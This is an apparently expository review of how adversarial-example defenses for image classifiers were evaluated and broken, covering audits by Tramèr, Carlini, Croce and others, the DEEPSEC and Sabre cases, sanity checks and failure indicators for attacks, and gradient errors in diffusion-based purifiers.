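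The audit's re-implementation of stochastic activation pruning, a defense that randomly switches off neurons in each layer, was wrong. The audit reported that averaging ten gradients per step reduced the defense's accuracy to zero. More than two years later, *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Carlini, 2020) reported that this attack does not work on a correct implementation. A version adapted with BPDA reduced accuracy to 0.1% at the same ε, so the audit's conclusion still held, but the published evidence for it had come from a faulty implementation. Carlini, who wrote the faulty implementation, says that it needed a different setting from the one in the original paper, and that this should have exposed the mistake.

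### Thirteen defenses with better evaluations

By 2020, nearly every new defense paper included some adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defenses to test whether those attacks were good enough. They reported that two of the papers had no adaptive test and a third had no explicit one, while the other ten had attempted one. Using only existing techniques, they showed that all thirteen defenses were less robust than claimed.

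Many of the original attacks used BPDA or EOT without adapting it to the new defense. The original evaluation of ME-Net, a defense that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, used BPDA but handled the randomness by restarting the attack. Tramèr and colleagues repeated that attack and measured 35% accuracy for the ordinary model and 50% for an adversarially trained one. When they averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions at each step, accuracy fell to 15% and 32%. The same network keeps more than 40% with adversarial training alone, without ME-Net.

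Two detectors in the audit assume that random noise affects natural and adversarial pictures differently, but Tramèr and colleagues used quite different attacks to defeat them.

#### A new loss for "The Odds are Odd"

Roth and colleagues (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, compare a picture's logits with and without added noise. Let y be the class that the model predicts, i any other class, and δ random noise. The detector rejects the picture if, for some i, the sum s₁ + s₂ is above a threshold, where

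s₁ = E[ z(x+δ)ᵢ − z(x+δ)_y ]

s₂ = z(x)_y − z(x)ᵢ

The second term is the predicted class's lead on the clean picture, and the first is minus its average lead under noise, so the sum is the amount of lead lost to noise. Suppose an ordinary picture has a lead of 5, which noise cuts to 4.5. The sum is 0.5 and the picture passes. PGD pushes the lead as high as it can, perhaps to 40, and if noise cuts that to 15, the sum is 25. CW stops just across the boundary between classes with a lead of, say, 0.1. Noise easily moves the picture back across the boundary, and if the other class then leads by 3, the sum is 3.1. Both sums are well above the ordinary picture's 0.5, so the detector can catch both attacks.

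The inventors had tried PGD with EOT, which makes the altered picture more resistant to noise but leaves the model overconfident. They reported a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

Tramèr and colleagues wanted altered pictures with ordinary confidence. They took an unaltered picture xₜ from another class and used PGD to minimize

‖ z(x′) − z(xₜ) ‖²

so that the altered picture x′ would produce the same logits as a natural one. This fooled the classifier every time. The detector caught 17% of the pictures with one kind of noise and 10% with ten kinds. They then applied EOT to this new loss, which made the logits match under noise as well, and the detection rate fell to zero, below the rate at which the detector rejects ordinary pictures. Hosseini and colleagues published a very similar attack independently, so the result does not depend on one team's code.

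#### A simpler attack on a detector with two checks

*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Hu et al., 2019) describes a detector that rejects an image if the model's predicted probabilities shift too much under noise, or if an attack run by the detector needs too many steps to change the image's label. The second check catches images that the model classifies with unnaturally high confidence.

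To test the detector, its designers combined four losses, one for fooling the classifier and three for passing the detector's checks. Two had no usable derivative, so the designers used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to approximate their gradients. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that gradient descent could reduce all four losses at once, since balancing even two is often difficult.

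They also noticed that, at ε = 0.1, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and more than 32% of the time with Carlini and Wagner's loss, although the two usually differ by a few percentage points. The gap arose because the code's version of PGD moved pixels by the raw gradient instead of the gradient's sign, and the gradient of cross-entropy can be 100,000 times smaller on a confident prediction than on an uncertain one. The detector used the same code to count its attack steps, so omitting the sign probably weakened the defense as well as the test.

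The replacement attack has no combined loss. It first runs 100 steps of ordinary PGD to get a confidently misclassified picture x′, then looks along the straight line between x′ and the original x:

x_α = α · x′ + (1 − α) · x

This line often contains a picture that withstands noise and is still close enough to the class boundary to pass the second check. Tramèr and colleagues first tried 1,000 evenly spaced points, which took several minutes per picture and sometimes failed because the range of values that worked was too narrow. They then used binary search. If a point withstands noise but lies too far from the boundary, the search moves towards the boundary. If the point is close enough but does not withstand noise, the search moves away. If a point fails both checks, the search starts again from a new x′. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector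 caught none of the pictures.

#### When better settings are enough

Some defenses needed no new attack at all. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) trains several networks to differ in the probabilities they give to wrong classes. Its inventors reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, using three close relatives of PGD with ten steps of ε/10. Tramèr and colleagues took the released weights and evaluation code and changed the attack a little at a time:

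| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| As published | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts on each image | 7% |
| Brendel and Bethge's attack added | 5% |
| That attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Brendel and Bethge's attack starts from a heavily altered, misclassified picture and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. It can therefore succeed where PGD, which starts near the original, gets stuck.

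Not every defense failed this badly. Asymmetrical adversarial training uses one adversarially trained detector per class. Tramèr and colleagues thought the design was sound and expected it to resist their attacks, but they found that the loss used in the original evaluation raised the scores of all the wrong detectors, although an attacker needs to fool only one. Targeting one class at a time reduced accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version of the defense and from 55% to 37% in the other. More steps and restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point. "Circumvented" in this audit can therefore mean anything from a total failure to a claimed accuracy that was about twenty points too high.

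### Whether anyone can automate the work

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that people must design adaptive attacks by hand and that no automated tool will be able to evaluate defenses comprehensively. They argue partly from what they call an informal principle, that for any proposed attack, someone can build a non-robust defense that stops it. They also cite evidence from AutoAttack, which had been tested on four of the thirteen defenses they studied. It only partly succeeded on two that they broke completely, and it does not apply directly to detectors.

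k-Winners-Take-All shows how far apart the results can be. AutoAttack left 18.5% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the picture at each step, which smooths out the jumps in the network's output, and this left an adversarially trained version with 0.16%. The published accuracies for the two tests differ slightly, at 52.4% and 50.0%, so the models may not be identical.

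The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. The principle applies to an attack that someone fixes before seeing the defense, such as AutoAttack. It does not rule out a program that reads the defense's code and writes a new attack, as an AI agent can. Experiments are needed to determine how well agents do this.

An attack can also be written for a class of defenses instead of a single one. Yu, Gao and Xu found in *MORA* (2022) that leading attacks considerably overestimate the robustness of ensembles trained so that an attack on one member does not transfer to the others. They proposed an attack that reweights the members, which an evaluator could run on any ensemble of this type without designing a new loss each time.

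### Defenses that adapt at test time

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examines nine defenses that run an optimization for each image. Some try to clean the image before classifying it, while others adjust the network. Most start from an existing fixed network, so the evaluation could test whether the extra computation makes that network more robust. The accuracies are for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, or 2/255 for the defense marked with an asterisk.

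| What the defense does for each image | Reported | Re-measured | Fixed network alone | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes features through a stable differential equation | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Corrects the activations in each layer* | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Cleans the picture with a hand-written objective and noise | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Cleans it with a hand-written objective, without noise | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
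| Cleans it with a self-supervised objective | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Cleans it in a single learned step | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Cleans it with a learned objective over several steps | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Cleans it with the help of other images | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Cleans it with a generative model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

All nine papers overstated robustness, by 5 to 52 points. Four defenses scored below their own fixed network, but three of them by two points or less, so it is safer to call the four "no better" than "worse". Croce and colleagues call the gains of the other five minor. That seems too harsh on the last defense, which raised an undefended network's robustness from zero to 33.7%, although ordinary adversarial training does better with no extra work at test time.

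The first row illustrates a problem with using AutoAttack in a transfer attack. The defense's inventors had run AutoAttack on the fixed network and tested their defense on the resulting pictures. But AutoAttack returns the original picture if it finds no adversarial example or if the network already misclassifies the picture. The fixed network was fairly robust, so most of the pictures they tested were unaltered. AutoAttack also stops as soon as the label changes, so the adversarial examples it finds may be too close to the decision boundary to transfer. Croce and colleagues repeated the test and measured 60.9% accuracy. When they instead ran APGD on every picture with several losses, without stopping at the first success, the defense's accuracy fell to 52.2%.

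BPDA was harder to use here than in 2018. Treating a single rounding step as the identity introduces little error, but the error can grow when a defense takes dozens of optimization steps. The best attack on one defense was RayS, which uses only the predicted label and no gradients. It reduced the defense's accuracy from the reported 79.2% to exactly the accuracy of the fixed network.

### The case of "Ensemble Everything Everywhere"

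*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, August 2024) reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, without adversarial training. The CIFAR-100 figure was about five points higher than that of the best model on RobustBench.

The defense makes four copies of the picture, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels. It adds noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels, slightly changes its contrast and color, and feeds the stacked copies to one network. The noise has a strength of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times the attacker's budget. The defense reads predictions from several layers of the network, because an attack that changes the final layer's prediction from "dog" to "car" often leaves the predictions of earlier layers unchanged.

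CrossMax combines these predictions. It first subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, then subtracts each class's highest value across the layers from all of that class's values, and finally takes the median, or the k-th highest value, for each class. This prevents one very confident layer from determining the result. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also point out that the layer supplying the k-th highest value changes as the attacker tries to raise that value.

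Given the earlier audits, this description suggests both random gradients and gradients that are valid only over tiny steps. But pictures that an attacker optimized against the defense looked to people like the target class, which was an unusual piece of evidence in its favor. Tramèr and colleagues had treated a similar property as a reason to trust asymmetrical adversarial training, because earlier robust models had shared it.

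Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, showed that the defense was not robust. After a correction, their attack reduces accuracy from 61.8% to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.9% to 13.6% on CIFAR-100. The starting accuracy on CIFAR-10 is below the advertised 72% because they did not test the strongest version of the defense.

The correction was necessary because the auditors' first attack, which had brought accuracy close to zero, violated the threat model. Fort (2025) explains the error in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, and the auditors acknowledged it. The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds and limited the changes in each round to 8/255, but after the first round it measured them from the previous round's output instead of the original image. Fort ran the code and found that the largest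 change was 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. Twenty rounds could reach 160/255. Comparing the final images with the originals would have revealed the mistake immediately.

Fort also attacked a stronger version of the defense, which combines 54 layers of a larger network, and kept every change within the budget. In preliminary results, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was more than 20%, higher than the auditors' 13.6%, as expected from a stronger model. An attack by the defense's own inventor gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Fort accepts that the defense is somewhat vulnerable, and the reply does not re-establish the original 48%.

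Fort also questions the measure itself, because some of the successful attacks seemed to change what people saw as well. At a lecture in November 2024, Fort showed the audience two altered pictures and a short list of labels, and most people chose the model's wrong answer ("road" for a house and "mountain" for a sea). If this is common, robust accuracy at 8/255 counts some reasonable answers as errors. Two pictures and a restricted list of labels cannot show how common it is. To find out, people would have to label a random sample of the successful attacks, with the unaltered pictures mixed in because many CIFAR images are hard to recognize at 32 × 32 pixels anyway.

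### Which defenses auditors choose

Adding up the audits of 2017, 2018, 2020 and 2022 gives 41 defenses, of which 39 failed in some sense. It would be a mistake to read this as a 95% chance that the next defense will fail, because none of the audits drew a random sample and each chose its defenses differently:

| Audit | How the auditors chose |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Every detector in the first seven papers to propose one |
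| 2018 | Every defense at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof |
| 2020 | Defenses from three leading conferences, one for each idea |
| 2022 | A varied set of recent defenses that adapt at test time |

The 2018 audit comes closest to a complete count, although it covers only one conference in one year. It left out two defenses with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. It included local intrinsic dimensionality, whose inventors told the auditors they had not intended it as a defense. Without it, the count would be six out of eight.

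Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses to teach a method, so if they expected two to fail for the same reason, they kept only one. They report every defense they selected, so they did not hide any that resisted, but the selection still favors unusual mechanisms. Researchers publish many small variations on adversarial training, and under this rule fifty of them count no more than a single unusual detector. Defenses in this family also hold up best, and they include both that survived in 2018.

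Croce and Hein's 2020 test of 49 models gives a rough idea of how much the selection of models matters. Their sample included many adversarially trained networks, and AutoAttack brought accuracy more than 10 points below the published figure for only 13 of the 49 models. Part of the difference from the audits comes from the attack, since a hand-written one would have lowered the accuracy of some of the other 36 further. But for an ordinary adversarially trained network, a special attack usually lowers accuracy only a little more than AutoAttack does.

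Other kinds of selection are harder to measure. Auditors are more likely to spend weeks on a surprising claim than on a modest one, and surprising claims are more often wrong. Researchers who fail to break a defense have little to publish. Selection also works in the opposite direction, since auditors tend to pick papers with public code that passed peer review at good conferences, and the defenses they never examine may be worse.

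## Testing the evaluation before believing it

Few readers of a robustness claim have the time or skill to write a new attack against it, but they can still check whether the original attack was capable of finding adversarial examples. The published numbers are sometimes enough to show that it was not, though checking can also take a few hours of work with the code. Re-implementations by outsiders need the same checks.

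### What went wrong in DEEPSEC

In *DEEPSEC*, Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019) re-implemented 16 attacks and 13 defenses on one platform and compared them on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted the paper. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, Carlini (2019) argued that both the code and the design of the experiments were wrong, and presented the same objections in a poster at that conference.

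The attacks succeeded much less often than they should have:

| Attack on an undefended model | Success rate in DEEPSEC | Success rate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 30.4% | 66% (Carlini's re-implementation, same model) |
| JSMA, which alters a few pixels heavily | 76% | 95% (CleverHans) |
| BIM, a close relative of PGD, ε = 0.3 | 75.6% | 100% (earlier paper) |
| PGD, ε = 0.3 | 82.4% | 100% (earlier paper) |

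FGSM takes a single step, so there is little to get wrong. In a draft of the critique, Carlini describes a good way to locate a fault in an evaluation. Carlini copied DEEPSEC's trained network into another framework and confirmed that both copies gave the same predictions and confidence on every image. Carlini then attacked the copy with CleverHans and fed the altered images to the original network, which misclassified as many of them as the copy had. The fault was therefore in DEEPSEC's attack, not in the network or the conversion.

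When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The gap to 66% is almost five standard deviations, so chance can't explain it. But if the other attacks vary as much, the results of two attacks that each ran once would have to differ by about 19 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. DEEPSEC reported no error bars. The spread is also odd, because plain FGSM has no random component and should give identical results on the same network and images.

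DEEPSEC's version of Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training had three faults. It trained on unaltered images as well as adversarial ones, used a small network although the original method calls for a large one, and stopped after 20 epochs instead of 83. DEEPSEC then ranked it below an older form of adversarial training that uses a weaker attack, a result that contradicts earlier direct tests.

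Carlini examined only four of *DEEPSEC*'s attacks and one of its defenses, but found a significant flaw in each. CleverHans already contained correct versions of all five, so comparing the implementations would have exposed the errors before publication. Ecosyste.ms' *DEEPSEC* page, last updated in August 2024, lists 15 open issues and gives May 2019 as the date of the latest code change.

The main comparison would have been flawed even if the code had been correct. Ling and colleagues generated adversarial examples on undefended models and then tested the defended models on those saved images, so they tested every defense only against transfer attacks. They replied that their stated setting was an attacker unaware of the defense, and the paper does describe the robustness it measures as "non-adaptive and white-box".

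The reply has some merit, since such attackers exist and Carlini accepts that the results give some information about how well attacks transfer. But a white-box attacker runs the attack on the defended model itself, even if nothing in the attack is specific to the defense. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, transferred and direct seven-step PGD attacks differed by as much as 36 points.

The reply also doesn't support the paper's general conclusion that all the defenses are "more or less" effective. According to Carlini, most of them had no robustness against the best attacks of the time. The reply doesn't justify the weak attacks in the table above either, since those results came from undefended models.

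### Why an average over attacks misleads

DEEPSEC summarized each defense by its average accuracy over all the attacks. A small example shows what this hides. Suppose two attacks each run on the same ten images, with ✗ marking the images they defeat:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 60% |
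| Attack B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 60% |
| Either | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 30% |

A white-box attacker can try both attacks on each image and keep whichever works. The model withstands both on only three of the ten images, so the correct upper bound on its robust accuracy is 30%, not 60%, which is both the average and the lower of the two accuracies.

Weak attacks also inflate the average. If the evaluator adds an attack that never succeeds, the average rises to 73%, while the worst case stays at 30%.

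DEEPSEC even averaged results across norms. Carlini explains that a score of 60% would mean that an attacker fails 60% of the time when they pick a norm at random (ℓ∞ half the time, ℓ2 45% and ℓ0 5%) and then pick one of the attacks for that norm at random, which no real attacker does.

Success rates can also mislead when their denominators differ. Against the adversarially trained model, DEEPSEC reported a success rate of 39% for LLC, a single-step attack, and 16.3% for ILLC, its stronger iterative version. But DEEPSEC tested only images that had already fooled the undefended model, which were 134 of 1,000 for LLC and all 1,000 for ILLC. LLC is therefore known to have fooled the defended model on about 52 images and ILLC on 163, so ILLC had more known successes despite its lower rate.

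### Checks that need only the published numbers

Some results can't occur if an attack is working properly. The 2019 advice by Carlini and colleagues includes most of the following checks:

| What should happen | Why | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A larger ε never raises accuracy | Every change within the smaller limit is also within the larger one | The attack uses its extra room badly |
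| With no limit on ε, the attack always succeeds | It could replace the whole image | No usable gradient, a poor loss or broken code |
| A white-box attack does at least as well as a black-box or transfer attack | The attacker has more information | Gradient masking |
| Many steps do at least as well as one | The attack can correct its course | Misleading gradients or a bad step size |
| Doubling the number of steps changes little | A finished search has little left to gain | The attack stopped too early |
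| Accuracy under attack is no higher than without it | The attacker could leave the image alone | Steps in the wrong direction, or the wrong label |

DEEPSEC failed the check on ε because, on MNIST, an attacker allowed to change each pixel by up to 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, succeeded less often than one limited to 0.2. In the draft, Carlini attributes a result of this kind to FGSM, which always takes a full-size step and can overshoot adversarial examples closer to the original.

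Accuracy at budgets this large can also be compared with random guessing. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same solid grey. A deterministic classifier must give all the grey images the same label, so with ten equally common classes it can be right at most 10% of the time. Any higher accuracy at this budget means the attack was weaker than turning every image grey.

An evaluation can pass one check for the wrong reason. If the gradient is zero, 1,000 steps achieve no more than ten, so the attack appears to have converged. An unlimited attack or a black-box attack would probably expose the problem, which is why RobustBench's warning compares white-box results with those of Square Attack. None of the checks in the table detects an attack that exceeds its own budget, like the one Fort found in the re-evaluation of a multi-resolution defense, so the evaluator also has to measure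 the returned images.

### Six indicators of a failed attack

Readers can tell from the published numbers that an attack failed, but not always why. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) record what happens during the attack and link each kind of failure to a remedy.

| Indicator | When it triggers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
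| Unstable predictions | At 100 random points very close to the image, the loss differs from the image's own loss by at least 10% on average | EOT |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that is not one | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimization | The best loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | More steps or larger ones |
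| Transfer failure | The result fools a simplified substitute but not the real defense | A loss that covers the whole defense |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a limit on ε | A different loss |

For the fourth indicator, "noticeably" means at least 1% of the total improvement. Suppose the attack lowers its loss from 10 to 2 over the whole run, and its best loss ten steps before the end was 2.4. The last ten steps account for 0.4 of the total improvement of 8, or 5%, so the attack stopped too early.

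Attack implementations commonly failed to report some successful attacks. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and TorchAttacks returned the last image it tried, even if an earlier one had already fooled the model.

They applied the indicators to seven defenses, most of which had evaluations already known to be wrong, and repaired the attacks accordingly. The accuracies come from 100 test images per defense:

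| Defense | Main fault in the attack | Original attack | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Gradients vanish numerically | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Noisy loss, too few steps | 67% | 9% |
| Input transformations | Random gradients | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Only ten steps | 48% | 0% |
| Detector from *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (one check only) | Raw gradients, so the steps are tiny | 77% | 1% |
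| JPEG compression | Attack ran on the undefended network | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection, a detector | Attack gets stuck in the rejection class | 75% | 3% |

No indicator triggered for the two controls, an undefended network with 0% accuracy under PGD and an adversarially trained network with 48%. Two indicators still triggered for k-Winners-Take-All after the repair, which correctly suggested that a better attack was possible; Tramèr and colleagues had already found one.

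The indicators also detected failures of APGD, a standard attack. With the difference of logits ratio loss, APGD left 68% accuracy on the detector from *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* and 20% on deep neural rejection. Switching to cross-entropy reduced them to 3% and 2%. An evaluator who had run APGD only with the ratio loss would still have had a warning, because an unconstrained attack with that loss failed on some images for both detectors.

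Two controls are too few to show how often the indicators raise false alarms, and a further experiment suggests that they do raise some. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD on six more recent models and called all six evaluations unreliable after the unconstrained attack failed on some images for every model. It failed on all ten images tested for one model, which is a serious warning, and on two to five out of ten for the other five models, all listed on RobustBench.

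One of those five comes from the paper that added unlabeled images to adversarial training. In Croce and Hein's tests of that method, the other three attacks in AutoAttack added almost nothing to targeted APGD. The indicator triggers if the attack fails on even one of the ten images, so a trigger is a reason to try another loss but weak evidence that the published accuracy is far off.

### Planting an adversarial example

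Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, give the attack a problem with a known answer. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Make random altered copies of the image, many well within the budget ε and at least one at a distance of exactly ε.
2. Pass the image and its copies through the defended network without its last layer, and save the outputs.
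3. Train a new last layer that gives label 0 to the image and the inner copies and label 1 to the copies at distance ε.
4. Run the original attack on this new two-class network, starting from the unaltered image.

The copies at distance ε are within the threat model and have the other label, so the new network certainly has an adversarial example. If the new layer can't separate the two groups perfectly, the evaluator skips the image. The score is the share of images on which the attack finds an adversarial example, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 95%. An attack that scores less may also have missed adversarial examples in the original defense. A low score means the evaluation is unreliable, but the defense could still be robust.

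The test must not be so easy that random changes to the input would pass it. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore also try about as many random changes as the attack makes queries. They advise starting with the hardest version of the test, making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds, and then checking that random changes succeed much less often. Without this check, a defense's developers could keep making the test easier until their attack passed.

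Detectors need two versions of the test. In one, the attack must find a planted example that escapes the detector. In the other, it must find an example that the detector catches. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both.

The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defenses failed the test. Two of the eleven had not been broken before:

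- Sarkar and colleagues reported 60.15% accuracy for their defense, but their attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. The evaluation code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues froze these statistics and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 100% on the test and reduced the defense's accuracy to 1% or less.
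- Yang and colleagues reported 99% accuracy for a detector, using an attack that ignored it. The attack scored 26% on one version of the test and 63% on the other. An attack that also imitated the internal features of a natural image scored 99% and reduced accuracy to below 12%.

These two cases are the best evidence for the method, because the test gave reason to doubt the evaluations before anyone had a successful attack. For most of the other defenses, Zimmermann and colleagues already knew that the evaluation was wrong.

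Two bad evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack tried to move each image away from the label the model predicted instead of the true label, so on images the model already misclassified, it sometimes corrected the mistake. The two-class network in the test never misclassifies the starting image, so the test can't reveal this error. An evaluator could find it by looking for images the model gets wrong before the attack and right afterwards. In the other, random changes alone succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test any harder.

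They also ran the test on an improved attack for each of the thirteen defenses. Four of these attacks scored below 95%, even though they had drastically lowered the defenses' accuracy. A weak attack can therefore be enough to refute a robustness claim, though not to support one.

### Sabre and the effect of one line

In 2024, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted another paper with a faulty evaluation. Diallo and Patras presented Sabre, a defense that filters each input before an adversarially trained network classifies it. They reported that Sabre cut the success rate of the best attacks from 29% to 11% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

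*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) identifies two impossible results in the Sabre paper. Sabre's reported accuracy was about 92.66% at ε = 0.5, a budget large enough to turn every picture solid grey. On a set of spoken commands, its reported accuracy was 83.57% without an attack and 95.68% under 20-step PGD. Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist, directed it to the relevant part of the paper, had it describe both problems, and then confirmed that its answers were correct.

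The cause was a single line in the evaluation code, which wrapped Sabre's filter in BPDA although the filter already had a usable gradient. The wrapper replaced that gradient with a much worse approximation. Carlini removed the wrapper and reran the original evaluation. Accuracy on MNIST fell below 5% at ε = 0.3, and to zero when the attack ran for 100 steps instead of seven. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell to zero.

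Diallo and Patras acknowledged the result and changed the code three times, and Carlini broke each new version:

| Version | What stopped the attack | Carlini's change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | A rounding step with a gradient that pointed the wrong way | Put BPDA around the rounding | 100% attack success on CIFAR-10, 21% on MNIST |
| Third | Rounding to eight levels, so the gradient was zero | Left out the rounding during the attack only | 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
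| Fourth | Ordinary PGD raised accuracy to 100% | Reversed the direction of each step | 4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |

On MNIST, the attack success rate against the second version was only 21%. This version rounded every pixel to black or white, which removes most small changes to images that are already nearly black and white. Earlier work had found that this rounding alone limits attacks to 13% success, so the rest of Sabre seems to have weakened the defense. The CIFAR-10 result for this version comes from a model that Carlini trained with the published code, because Diallo and Patras had not supplied one.

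In their response, Diallo and Patras said they had used BPDA to ensure the code was differentiable regardless of implementation details. They said accuracy rose under attack because the filter acts more strongly on noisier inputs and also removes noise that was in the original recordings. This might explain why a particular attack raises accuracy, but a competent attacker would leave the recording unchanged if every change helped the defender.

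They accepted that the argument about ε = 0.5 is sound in theory but replied that no particular attack is guaranteed to find the changes. That is true, so high accuracy under such an attack is not evidence of robustness. They also considered attacks designed for Sabre outside the scope of their paper, which would limit the claim to robustness against a fixed list of attacks.

The repeated changes also left it unclear which defense the paper had evaluated. Diallo and Patras first told Carlini that rounding was a necessary part of Sabre and was missing from the first release. They later told him that the version without rounding matched the original experiments, but that last version did not reproduce the published accuracy of 93% under PGD.

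### Wrong gradients through diffusion models

The Sabre error was easy to correct once someone found it, but even a careful evaluator may struggle to compute the right gradient for defenses based on diffusion models.

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise from images in many small steps. DiffPure, a 2022 defense, adds noise to the input image to drown out the attacker's changes, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. An exact white-box attack has to compute gradients through every denoising step, and storing all the intermediate results takes a lot of memory.

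Evaluators therefore used approximations such as BPDA. In 2023, most developers of diffusion-based purification defenses regarded it as the strongest available white-box attack, according to Lee and Kim (2023) in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares how different purifiers alter clean images. It finds that BPDA's usual assumption, that the output is close to the input, is reasonable for blurring and JPEG compression, which preserve most of the image's structure. Diffusion purifiers change even clean images more, so BPDA works much less well on them.

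DiffPure's original evaluation used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving an equation backwards to recover the gradient. Lee and Kim point out that this makes the gradient only as accurate as the numerical solver. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) computed exact gradients through the whole defense, averaged them over its randomness, and found that both DiffPure and a similar defense, GDMP, did worse than originally reported. DiffPure's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.64%, but *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites later estimates of 46.84% and 45.83%.

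Limited memory is now a weaker reason for not using exact gradients. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes an attack that recomputes the details of each denoising step when the gradient calculation needs them, instead of storing them. This gives the exact gradient but takes more computing time.

#### How many attempts the attacker gets

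A random purifier may give the right answer on one attempt and the wrong answer on the next. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) argue that diffusion purifiers had looked robust because evaluations used inaccurate gradients and tested each altered picture only once. Suppose the defense classifies an altered picture correctly 70% of the time. A single test will probably count the picture as robust, but an attacker who submits it five times has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of getting at least one wrong answer.

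The right number of attempts depends on the threat model. A defense could look excellent if an attack must succeed ten times out of ten, as Athalye and colleagues required, and useless if one success in ten is enough. A paper on a randomized defense therefore has to state which rule it used.

*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) also criticizes single tests, and it objects to EOT, the usual remedy for randomness. Different random purifications of the same picture may require different changes, and averaging their gradients, as EOT does, can give a direction that works for none of them. The paper's attack concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to exploit.

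#### A missing second derivative

Some newer purifiers run an optimization on each picture instead of a fixed series of denoising steps. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, explain why attacks on them often go wrong. Let z₀ be the incoming picture and G the quantity that the purifier tries to lower. Each step is

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − η ∇G(zₜ)

where η is the step size. By the chain rule, the attack's gradient must include the following factor for each step:

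∂zₜ₊₁ / ∂zₜ = I − η ∇²G(zₜ)

Here I is the identity matrix and ∇²G is the matrix of second derivatives. If the code computes ∇G but does not record how it depends on zₜ, the second term disappears and every factor becomes I. The attack then treats the purifier as if it did nothing, so the evaluator has unintentionally applied the simplest form of BPDA.

Suppose the purifier halves one pattern of changes at every step and leaves another alone. After ten steps, about a thousandth of the first pattern remains. A correct gradient directs the attack toward the second pattern, but the faulty gradient weights both equally, so the attack uses much of its budget on changes that the purifier removes.

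Wesego and Rooshenas applied corrected gradients to CLIPure, a defense of this type presented in 2025. Its robust accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0% both fell to 0.0%.

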